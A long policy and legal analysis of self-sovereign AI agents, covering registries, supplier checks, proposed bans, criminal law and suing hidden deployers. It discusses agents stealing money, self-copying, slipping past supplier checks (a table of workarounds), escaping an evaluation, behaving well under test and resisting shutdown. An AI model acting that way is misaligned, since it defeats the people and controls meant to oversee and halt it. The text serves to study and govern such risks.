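The scheme therefore depends on how many organizations ask agents for registration. Any business can adopt the rule on its own by refusing unregistered agents, as it would refuse an unidentified customer, and each business that does so adds to the reasons for registering an agent. Banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts because, according to a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, there is no agreed standard for verifying an agent or what its customer authorized. A register would let those banks admit some agents, which may be a stronger commercial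 reason to build the register than the threat from self-sovereign agents.

AULA is still a design, though simulations are under way. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their statements about the failures it would prevent are design claims, which still need a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks.

### One unregistered agent at each checkpoint

Suppose the agent that stole the $50 million copies itself and gives the copy part of the money. The copy runs on an open-weight model, has no owner on record and is not in any register. Suppose also that all these proposals are in force, but each only among the suppliers willing to adopt it.

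| What the copy wants | Who turns it away | Where it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A cloud company that verifies every customer | An open market such as Akash, or a seller that checks only large accounts |
| A better model | A company that sells access to its model and verifies customers | An open-weight model that it can download |
| An identity | The AULA registry, because the copy has no owner | ERC-8004, with a wallet and a web domain |
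| Paid work | A client whose payment contract requires a reputation | A client who sets no such condition or pays directly |
| Business with a bank or large company | Any organization that admits only registered agents | An organization that does not check |
| Dollars for its cryptocurrency | An exchange that verifies customers | Suppliers that accept cryptocurrency |
| Construction equipment | An operator that requires a responsible human | Equipment it can break into |

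The copy needs computing power, a model and a means of payment, so a complete block on any one of them would stop it. But a block is complete only if every supplier takes part. In the table, the copy gets around the block in each of the first three rows and can pay in cryptocurrency, so it survives, although it loses the best computers, the best models and most respectable customers.

An agent might also stop buying computing power and run on stolen machines, where it would not have to deal with a seller. Blycha and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model copied itself to all eight machines on a network in four out of five trials. The testers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the result shows that a model can install and run itself elsewhere, not that it could defeat real defenses. Blycha and colleagues say that AULA does not prevent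 agents from taking over machines and leave that problem to network security.

### Migration to permissive services

Agents and their deployers can move to whichever services vet their customers least. Hu and Rong call this enforcement migration and cite as an example the miners who moved abroad after China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021.

One reply is that moving costs money. If the agent in Qu and colleagues' figures that earns $200 a week spends $168 on its model, a 20 percent higher price from permissive hosts would raise that bill to $201.60, and the agent would run at a loss even before other expenses. Most self-sovereign agents so far have had thin or erratic incomes, so a modest extra cost could end many of them. Higher prices would do little to stop a rich agent. At $168 a week, $50 million would keep the thief running for more than 5,000 years, and at triple the price it would still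 last more than 1,900. Rules for suppliers are therefore likely to remove the poorest agents first, and those are not necessarily the most dangerous. Stopping a rich agent depends much more on whether anyone can freeze its money.

Hu and Rong reply that governments would have to coordinate only a small number of builders, which is easier than finding countless anonymous deployers. This argument is strongest for sealed hardware. According to *Sovereign Agents*, Intel, AMD and Nvidia are among the few companies that make the necessary chips. Outsiders trust a sealed program because the chip maker's technology verifies it, and the chip maker could stop verifying machines whose operators ignore the rules. The argument is weakest for blockchains and computing markets, because anyone can copy their software and start a new version without the checks.

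AULA's approach to migration is also the opposite of Ball's. AULA turns away every ownerless agent, which by Ball's reasoning would drive lawful ones toward permissive services and help those services stay in business. Blycha and colleagues would answer that if an ownerless agent causes harm, its victims have nobody to sue, however well it behaved before. Ball's argument is stronger if many ownerless agents would earn money lawfully when allowed to. If most would steal whenever it was profitable, admitting them to the legitimate economy would mainly expose more people to theft.

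### Surveillance and the loss of anonymity

A system that can trace every agent can also trace many people, and Ball acknowledges that his plan requires unique identifiers for human users too. He would protect anonymous speech, and suggests that a social media site could verify that a person wrote a post without learning who. People would lose anonymity only when they seek a dangerous resource, such as a large amount of computing power or synthetic DNA.

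It is difficult to control access to resources without also affecting speech. A dissident who publishes through an agent needs a server to run it on, and if sellers must verify even small customers, they will have her name on file. A verification threshold high enough to exempt her would also exempt a self-sovereign agent that costs a dollar an hour to run. No design avoids this choice, because sellers can't tell the two customers apart at the time of purchase.

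Blycha and colleagues would reduce what the public can see. AULA's open register contains no names, prices or contract terms. It shows only that an agent is registered, that an identified person stands behind it, and that nobody has revoked its authority. The registrar knows the person's identity and discloses it as local law provides. This is reasonable protection against competitors, but people's protection from their government depends on local law, and the registrar's files would attract thieves.

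Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) observe in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that people usually respond to the dangers of automated systems by proposing more automated systems, for identity, registration and licensing, and that each new system leaves less room for human judgment. They want humans to lead audits and developers to record the goals that humans set for each agent.

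The usual reply is that humans are too slow. In AULA's version of this reply, a person makes the decision beforehand, when writing the limits, and sees only the cases that the limits do not settle. Blycha and colleagues admit that reviewers who face too many such cases may start approving them by reflex, and that their design does not address the quality of a reviewer's judgment. Almeida and colleagues' remedies also have a gap, since they assume that a human set the agent's goals and will cooperate with the audit. If an agent's deployer has vanished, automatic refusal may be the only control available when the agent tries to pay. Almeida and colleagues' concern is stronger for the millions of ordinary agents that would have to pass the same checks.

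### Standard-setters and democratic authority

The people who write constitutive rules gain power over everyone who uses the system, and most are currently private parties. Singh (2026) reports that people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase wrote ERC-8004. ERC-8183 began as an internal system at the company Virtuals Protocol, according to Ethernal. The company Nooriam developed and currently maintains the protocols for AULA's public records and credentials. Ball is unsure who should build his identification system but suggests it may be a start-up or non-profit. He thinks an effort led by the US government would probably fail, because he doubts the government's competence and because Americans distrust federal identification schemes.

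These bodies have technical skill and mostly publish their work for comment. But nobody elected them, and several have a financial interest in agents doing more business. Hu and Rong call this danger technocratic capture and set four conditions that rules built into infrastructure should meet.

*Legitimacy* means that someone with proper authority has approved the rules. A building code can require fire exits because a legislature authorized it, but ERC-8004 has no equivalent authorization. Blockchains often let users vote instead, but turnout is usually low. Votes also usually come with tokens, so the wealthy have more votes, and anyone without tokens, probably including a pedestrian injured by an agent, has no say.

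*Contestability* means that people can challenge the rules and change them. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for building rules into a blockchain, which is that nobody can easily alter them. Hu and Rong suggest upgrade procedures and rules that expire unless somebody renews them. But anyone who can upgrade a rule can also weaken it, under pressure from a government or in exchange for a bribe, so the designers face much the same dilemma as the builders who did not want to give anyone a kill switch.

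*Transparency* requires that people affected by a rule have a readable account of what it does, which values it reflects and what its designers gave up. Published code alone is not enough. AULA meets this requirement fairly well, at least between the parties to a contract, because the limits on an agent are written in ordinary legal language as well as in code.

*Non-domination*, an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, means nobody should hold arbitrary power over others, even if they use it kindly. A blacklist is a plain example of such power. Ball's sketch does not specify who would judge an agent to be a criminal, what evidence they would need, or how the owner of a wrongly listed agent could appeal. Under the version that punishes a whole model family, a mistake could shut down thousands of businesses in an afternoon.

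Blycha and colleagues come closest to an institutional answer. They argue that companies that build AI agents should not run the infrastructure that governs them, and they want a registrar that is independent of every developer and deployer and owes duties to a court or regulator. A government could run the register itself or set standards for an accredited operator. They also suggest that control of the protocols could pass from Nooriam to an independent standards body. A legislature could go further and put the main decisions in a statute, including who must check, who may refuse, and how to appeal, leaving only the technical format to engineers. A statute would supply much of the missing authority, but only within one country, and the suppliers most willing to serve an unregistered agent may be elsewhere.

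## The view that such agents should not be built or released

The agent that stole $50 million can keep running as long as some supplier will take its money, and its programmer cannot stop it. Her last certain chance to prevent the theft was just before she launched the agent. Supporters of a ban therefore want the law to intervene before launch by forbidding people to release agents that nobody can stop. Some versions of the ban would also forbid building them.

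The argument has four steps:

1. Money cannot make good some harms, such as deaths.
2. Nobody can recall an unstoppable agent once it starts doing harm.
3. Liability comes only after the harm, and it deters only people who expect to be caught and can pay.
4. The law should therefore forbid release, the last step that a person controls.

The first step is true of many things that governments allow. Cars and medicines kill people every year, and most countries license them instead of banning them. The step also doesn't apply to the theft, because returning the victims' money would undo their loss. On its own, it supports a ban only on agents that might do something like disable a hospital, which an agent that writes blog posts seems unlikely to do. Supporters of a ban can answer that a deployer doesn't know at launch which kind of agent she has. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent with a harmless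 purpose may drift into crime if it keeps finding that crime pays better, and that it could hire people online to do the physical work.

The second step matters more when an agent does harm repeatedly. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of committing a theft each month. Over five years it would commit six thefts on average, whereas an agent halted after its first theft would commit about one. Now suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of causing one enormous disaster. Switching it off afterward would not reduce that chance. An off switch helps only if a warning comes first, such as a smaller accident or the discovery of a flaw in the same model. The impossibility of recall is therefore a strong reason to ban agents that repeatedly do moderate harm. The irreparable harms in the first step would justify restricting some agents even if they have off switches.

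Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules made in advance, which can be used to check the third step. Two of them favor rules here, because many people who might launch these agents could not pay for all the harm and would be likely to escape a lawsuit. The third favors lawsuits when the people engaged in an activity understand its risks better than a regulator does. That advantage is small here, because a deployer who has given up control knows little more than anyone else about what her agent will do in eight months. Only the fourth, the cost of administration, clearly favors lawsuits, since courts deal only with the agents that cause harm.

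The four steps leave out what people would lose under a ban. They would lose little from a ban on agents that *nobody* can halt, because builders could still get most of the protection they want against dishonest owners from an agent that several people must act together to halt. They would lose more from a ban on building unstoppable agents than from a ban on releasing them, because researchers may need to build a self-copying agent on an isolated network to learn how to defend against one.

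### Two proposals from researchers

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, sorts agents into five levels by how much the model decides. The levels range from a model that has no influence on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code beyond any limits people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and they oppose developing agents at the highest level. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

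Developers did not follow this advice, and agents that write and run their own code are now ordinary office tools. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale measures an agent's autonomy, not its sovereignty in Hu and Rong's sense, so it is a poor guide to which agents nobody can stop.

Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a different prohibition in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024. The paper concerns "long-term planning agents", which prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. A sufficiently capable one would have reason to stop people from doing anything that would interfere with its goal, such as switching it off.

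Cohen and colleagues argue that safety tests cannot settle whether such an agent is dangerous. The agent can behave well until its release if it recognizes the test, and a test that gives it a real opportunity to escape is itself dangerous. They conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

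The escape of OpenAI's agents during an evaluation fits the second half of this dilemma. It is imperfect evidence because the California Attorney General blames a flawed testing environment, and a better one might have contained them. Two of the five, Bengio and Russell, have continued to argue for this view. In October 2025 they signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

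### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a similar idea to Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

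An agent can fall under the bill without being superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading companies already develop.

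The bill's sponsors also discuss resistance to shutdown, though how the bill would treat it is less clear. Sanders and Casar call "subverting shutdown commands" a dangerous capability and say the new department would supervise its removal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill would prohibit programs with that capability. The difference matters for self-sovereign agents because a developer can remove a capability only from a system it still controls. An order to remove it would be useless once such an agent is running.

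Even a prohibition is hard to apply to these agents. An agent in sealed hardware doesn't subvert shutdown commands, because nobody can send it one, and its model might be perfectly obedient. The bill defines danger by what a model can do, but an agent's resistance to being stopped comes mostly from where it runs and who holds its keys. A prosecutor would have an easier case against the programmer whose agent broke into the lending service, because hacking is on the list.

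Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because the bill applies to funding and possession, it could apply to an investor or to someone who has only downloaded an open-weight model with one of the six traits.

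The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill might attract some Republicans, but it would not apply to an agent built to resist being stopped if the agent runs on a modest model and never tries to improve it.

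Some people who want stricter rules also oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban that one country adopts alone. This objection is much weaker against a ban on releasing unstoppable agents. A country that gives up superintelligence may fall behind its rivals, but it is hard to see what it would lose by keeping off switches on its agents.

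Microsoft has drafted a voluntary counterpart for its own models, the Humanist AI Code of Conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

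If the training works, a code like this should help with disobedient agents. It would help much less with deliberately unstoppable ones, because training a model to accept shutdown is no use if its deployer has made sure that nobody can give the order. It also does not bind anyone who builds on another company's open-weight model.

### Whether releasing an agent is already a crime

The closest precedent is the worm, or self-spreading program, that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released in November 1988 to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread without attracting attention, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that they had one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. This protection against being stopped made the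 worm multiply much faster than he expected, and computers around the country crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Prosecutors had to prove that he intended to enter other people's computers without authorization, but not that he intended any damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine.

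Morris's intention was plain because he wrote a program to enter other people's computers, whereas the programmer in the theft example wrote one to trade. Congress has amended the federal statute since Morris's trial, and other jurisdictions have passed their own laws.

| Offense | What the accused did | What the accused knew or intended | The programmer whose trading agent later breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
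| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, transmission | Transmitted code that damaged a computer | Knew of the transmission and intended the damage | Not guilty unless she intended damage |
| Same act, access | Entered a computer without authorization and caused damage | Intended the entry and, for the more serious version, was reckless about damage | Probably not guilty, since she intended no entry |
| Computer Misuse Act 1990 (England and Wales), section 3 | Did or caused an unauthorized act to a computer | Knew it was unauthorized, and intended to impair the computer or was reckless about doing so | Hard to convict, since she knew of no break-in at launch |
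| California Penal Code, section 502, contaminants | Introduced a "computer contaminant", such as a worm | Knew that she was introducing it | Depends on whether she designed the agent to act without computer owners' permission |

The English offense looks the most promising for a prosecutor because recklessness is enough for one of its elements, the impairment of the computer. In English law, recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, so a programmer who had read about earlier thefts by agents and launched hers anyway might well be reckless. But the prosecutor must also prove that she knew the act was unauthorized, and she could truthfully say that she expected her agent to trade lawfully. A more serious English offense, which carries a life sentence in the worst cases, also requires proof of this knowledge.

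California's offense comes closest to making release itself a crime, because a prosecutor does not have to prove damage. But it was clearly written for worms and viruses, and it may not cover an agent that pays to rent the computers it runs on, since it has their owners' permission to be there.

Releasing an unstoppable agent is therefore probably not a crime in itself in either country, although no court has decided the point. It is a crime if the deployer intends the agent to steal or break in. The programmer could also commit a crime later if she accepts her share of the $50 million after learning where it came from, because laws against money laundering and handling stolen property generally depend on what the person knew. If the agent killed somebody, a prosecutor could consider manslaughter, which does not depend on who accessed which computer.

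A legislature that wanted to punish release itself would have to decide what the deployer must have known. The Sanders and Casar bill uses recklessness, which American criminal law usually defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Among the people described in Hyperdimensional who plan to release swarms of agents, this standard could oddly protect the fanatics who sincerely think computation is always safe, because they could argue that they saw no risk. The performance artists, who may be well aware of the danger, could be convicted.

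British wildlife law avoids this problem. Ball compares the arrival of self-sovereign agents to the introduction of a new species into an ecosystem, and the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 makes it an offense to release certain non-native animals into the wild or allow them to escape. A prosecutor need not show that the accused foresaw any harm, but anyone who took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence has a defense. A similar law for agents would convict the believer but not a laboratory whose agent escaped despite good security. This is a better model than recklessness, provided the law clearly defines which agents may not be released.

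### Whether a ban would make matters worse

A ban on release applies to people, so it need not raise Ball's objection that a full ban would drive lawful agents already at large into crime. A legislature could imprison anyone who releases an unstoppable agent and still let existing agents trade under Ball's identification plan. Ball may be open to this, since Hyperdimensional allows that deliberate release might one day count as a crime. However, release becomes more tempting if the agent can then earn money legally, so courts would at least have to confiscate whatever the agent pays its deployer.

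Ball also considers self-sovereign agents inevitable, whatever governments do, and thinks that people might need more open-weight models to defend themselves. Ball is unsure whether there will be few of these agents or a vast population, and a ban could affect the number even if some are inevitable. A law can be worth having without eliminating what it prohibits, as laws against arson are.

Qu and colleagues argue that legal risk may not deter people who act out of ideology, malice or curiosity, particularly when launching an agent is cheap, and that regulation cannot rule out anonymous releases. A ban could even make the average agent more dangerous, because careful companies would obey it, leaving only people who don't care about the law to build such agents.

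If the first self-sustaining agents pay their developers, as Qu and colleagues expect, investigators can try to trace the payments. Those developers probably also have careers and savings to lose. A ban should therefore work best against the agents that are likely to come first, and worst against an anonymous enthusiast who wants nothing in return. Qu and colleagues warn that even a small number of agents could do disproportionate damage, as early malware did. The ban's weakness against such enthusiasts is a good reason to restrict suppliers as well, but it doesn't justify leaving release legal.

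A criminal law would also let the police act earlier than a court can in a lawsuit. The wealthy people who told Ball about their plans have not yet injured anyone, so nobody can sue them for damages. If release were a crime, taking serious steps toward it could be an attempt, and agreeing with others to do it could be a conspiracy.

### Defining the forbidden agent

Engineers design most important software to survive failures. The software behind an online shop may restart programs that crash, keep copies in several cities and move work away from a broken machine without human approval. A law against "software that resists being shut down" could make all of this illegal.

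Defining the category by an AI's ability to escape control narrows it without making it much clearer. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would have a federal program assess, among other systems, those that could modify themselves to circumvent human control. That wording is clear enough for deciding what to test but too vague to define a crime, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

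Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent more exactly, by four properties, although they wrote these for analysis and not for a statute. Suppose a legislature adopted the four properties and a court applied them to Bitcoin, Spore.fun and an imaginary customer service agent. This agent runs on three clouds at once for a company, earns more than it costs, and revises its own instructions.

| Property | Customer service agent | Bitcoin | Spore.fun |
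|---|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resource autonomy | Partly, since it covers its costs but the company owns the account | Arguably, since it pays the people who run it in coins | Yes, though its income is precarious |
| Persistence | No, because the company can delete every copy | Yes | Probably, depending on how its kill switch works |
| Adaptive capability | Yes | Arguably, since it adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks | Limited |

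The definition correctly excludes the customer service agent, but only because the company that owns it can still stop it. None of the three cloud companies could do so alone, so a definition based only on whether a supplier could stop the agent would make its owner a criminal. Bitcoin arguably meets all four conditions, so only the words "AI system" would exclude it. Lawyers would dispute whether those words covered a system that combined fixed trading rules with a small language model. Spore.fun is the closest of the three examples to what a ban is meant to prevent, but it might fall outside the definition because Qu and colleagues consider projects like it limited in their ability to adapt.

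A criminal statute should drop adaptive capability as a requirement, since an agent that cannot adapt is no easier to switch off. It should also focus on the deployer's conduct. For example, it could prohibit deploying an AI system that acts without step-by-step human direction and can obtain its own computing power, unless an identified person or group keeps a working way to halt every copy. This resembles the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, but it would apply whether or not a system counted as high-risk.

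Under this version, the customer service agent is lawful as long as the company can delete it. The law still does not cover Bitcoin, but only because Bitcoin is not AI. Spore.fun's automatic kill switch would not meet the requirement, so whoever deployed the agents would be guilty unless someone could also stop them at will.

Deployers could evade the statute by launching an agent with a working switch and then destroying the key. The statute would have to treat destroying the key as a release too, and require regular tests of the switch, much as building owners have to test fire alarms. It should also require at least two people to each hold a key that works independently, because even an honest owner could die with the only key, and then nobody could stop the agent.

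## Can a responsible person be found and brought to court?

Damages and criminal penalties both require a defendant. In the theft example, the victims knew who had launched the trading agent. If they had only the address of the wallet that received their $50 million, then to sue they would have to connect the agent to a person, serve that person with court papers, and find a court with jurisdiction over the defendant.

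### Evidence that connects an agent to a person

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identification" for tying an AI's acts to a human or company. It relies on four main kinds of evidence. Logs record what an agent did. Account records show who rented its server or paid for its model. Payment trails can lead from a wallet to an exchange that has the customer's name on record. An agent identifier, such as a digital signature on each web request, points to whoever registered it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a governance framework for organizations that use AI, would give each agent a permanent identifier that appears in every log entry, require logs that reveal any tampering, and make a named human accountable for the agent.

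Different parties hold different pieces of this evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the victim of an attack can't see which account is behind it, and the company that hosts the model, which has the account, can't see the attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic. The two companies found the connection only when their separate investigations met.

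Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorized investigator plant a distinctive marker, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for the marker within a narrow period to find the account running the agent. A careful criminal could use software to rewrite everything before it reaches the model, so the investigator can instead vary features that the agent needs for its task, such as a web page's subject and layout. In tests, the simple markers worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade them, and the subtler ones still worked after rewriting.

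The method needs a company that hosts the model and keeps logs, so it would not find a programmer whose agent runs an open-weight model in sealed hardware. Chocron and colleagues also accept that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident and that the difficulty is how many incidents there are. The police would probably spend months on a $50 million theft, but not on an agent that harasses one shop.

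Identifiers can also mislead. In Arbel and colleagues' example of the home network, the logs name a version of Claude, which might suggest that its maker, Anthropic, was responsible, but the culprit could be a stranger who manipulated another company's model and set a trap for Claude. Even well-meaning people would rather not have their names on their agents, because any agent might get them sued. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a signed web request authenticates the sender but does not prove that a language model took part. The lack of that proof matters little to a court looking for the sender, unless somebody has stolen the key.

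### How many agents carry a name

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Only seven published stable details that would let a website recognize them, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. These figures are a year old and depend on what companies chose to publish.

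Poor labeling is a less serious problem for these products than it looks, because each has a known developer and many require a customer account. Once a court identifies the product that caused the damage, it can often order the developer to name the customer.

Agents on blockchains have the opposite problem: they may have an identifier but no name. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations in ERC-8004, the public register of agents, across three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description and listed at least one service, or about 12,000 agents (7 percent) in total. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum. Of these, 2,144 linked to a description, and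 only 72 of the links produced usable information.

The wallet that registered an agent may also play no part in running it. Xiong and colleagues found one account, associated with a platform called Nookplot, that received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses.

None of these studies counts how many running agents have a named operator. They also miss the agents that matter most here, since a deployer who wants to avoid a lawsuit has no reason to register.

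### A deployer behind a pseudonym

American courts can allow a case against an unnamed "John Doe" and order third parties to disclose what they know. A cryptocurrency exchange is often the most useful source, because somebody had to put money into the agent's wallet before it could earn any. If that money came from an exchange account, the exchange may have a copy of the deployer's passport. A deployer who funds the agent only once, through a mixing service like Tornado Cash, leaves much less evidence.

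Delivering the papers has become easier. Hu and Rong note that courts have experimented with serving people through blockchain tokens. In *LCX AG v. John Does* (2022), a New York court let an exchange that had lost about $8 million send a token to the thief's wallet with a link to the court papers. This makes sense when the thief controls the wallet, but if only the agent can open it, the deployer may never learn of the token. A judge would need another channel, such as the social media account the deployer used to advertise the agent.

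A payment trail that looks convincing on a screen can also fail in court. In *D'Aloia v. Persons Unknown*, an English court allowed a fraud victim in 2022 to serve papers by crypto token. But the victim's claim against a Thai exchange failed at trial in 2024 because he could not prove that the stolen coins had reached the account in question.

If the deployer is pseudonymous, a court can reach exchanges and hosting companies first, and can reach the deployer only if those businesses' records contain a real name.

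### Token holders as partners

Many decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) have no office or directors, only token holders who vote on what the group does. Federal judges in California have still let people sue these DAOs.

In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner had operated the software through a company until August 2021, when it handed control to the token holders. The CFTC alleged that the transfer was meant to make the business "enforcement-proof".

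The CFTC could not find an address for the DAO, so it submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. Someone soon posted there about the lawsuit and what to do next. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Paradigm, objected to this method and argued that the DAO could not be sued. At a hearing, the CFTC disclosed that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, and Judge William Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve them too.

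Orrick rejected the objections in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). California law recognizes an unincorporated association when two or more people join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Ooki's token holders had the common purpose of governing the software, and they controlled the keys that let them change its code, suspend trading and move money. Holders who never voted also counted as members. Orrick added that the platform had allegedly broken the law and "someone must be responsible".

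Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned further violations and ordered the website removed. But the judgment did not hold any individual member liable, and DL News wrote that how to collect the money was "anyone's guess". The CFTC had done better against people it could name, since Bean, Kistner and their company had already settled for a $250,000 penalty.

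Victims of a theft sued the same DAO, under its earlier name, in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. A hacker had tricked one of its developers and stolen about $55 million, including about $1.7 million from the people suing. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that their complaint adequately alleged a general partnership, as the law firm Patton Sullivan Brodehl recounts in *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, so victims could use this theory to pursue one rich token holder for the whole loss.

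*Samuels v. Lido DAO* tested the theory on professional investors. Lido is a service that earns rewards for people who deposit cryptocurrency. The plaintiff lost money on tokens it had issued and sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the partnership claim proceed. Under California law, people who run a business together as co-owners can be partners "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that the complaint plausibly described Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly as partners because they had allegedly helped govern Lido. The complaint did not allege this of the fourth firm, Robot Ventures. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* overstates the result by reporting that the court found all four firms to be partners.

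The rulings in *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* decided only whether the claims could go ahead, so they awarded no money. They also leave it unclear who counts as a member. Orrick held that owning a token was enough to belong to the association, while Chhabria looked for participation in governance. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, warn that courts may treat every token holder as a partner, and recommend forming a legal entity and considering insurance. Wyoming made it easier to form one in 2024, with a statute that lets nonprofit DAOs become legal entities whose members are not liable for the DAO's debts. Victims can sue such a DAO itself but can no longer reach its members' own money.

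These cases would help more with some AI agents than with others. If an agent's token holders can vote to change its instructions or stop it, they closely resemble Ooki's members, and a court could serve those it can identify. But an agent that its token holders can stop is not fully self-sovereign. If the tokens carry no votes, as with many novelty tokens, the holders resemble fans or speculators more than partners. The partnership theory would be stronger against them if they had a right to a share of the agent's profits, because California law generally presumes that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner.

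### A chain of many contributors

An agent may also be the work of people who never formed a group. For example, a company might publish a model, a stranger might remove its safeguards, a hobbyist might write the software that turns it into an agent, and somebody else might rent out the computer it runs on. Philosophers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility in such cases the problem of many hands.

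A court can reach any contributor it can identify and locate, but the victims still need a legal basis for holding each one liable. American law has a few rules for cases where any of several people could have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, who could not show whose shot had hit him. California's highest court made each shooter prove that the shot was not his. The rule works when all the possible culprits are in court and all were careless. Often neither will be true of an agent's contributors, because some are anonymous and others did nothing wrong by publishing a general-purpose tool.

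Victims may then pursue whoever is easiest to find. Hu and Rong cite what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The hobbyist who published code under a real name could be blamed in this way while the stranger who removed the safeguards stays hidden. Better records would protect the hobbyist as well as the victims.

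### A deployer who has died or vanished

When a deployer dies, victims can usually sue the estate, but only for a limited time. California generally allows one year from the death to sue over the dead person's liabilities, even those that had not yet arisen when the person died. An agent with money in its wallet could easily run for longer than that. Similarly, people can generally sue a Delaware corporation for only three years after it dissolves.

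If the deployer has vanished but is probably alive, a court can allow the papers to be delivered another way and rule in the deployer's absence, as Judge Orrick did in the Ooki DAO case. The victims could then seize any house or bank account the deployer left behind.

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, compares an agent whose principal has died to a feral animal. In its account, nobody answers for the harm that feral animals do, which suggests that the public would bear the loss when such an agent causes harm. The agent can go bankrupt, but anyone who adds money to its wallet can revive it decades later. This suggests a new defendant, the person who knowingly pays to restart a dead stranger's agent. A court could judge that choice much as it would judge the choice to launch one.

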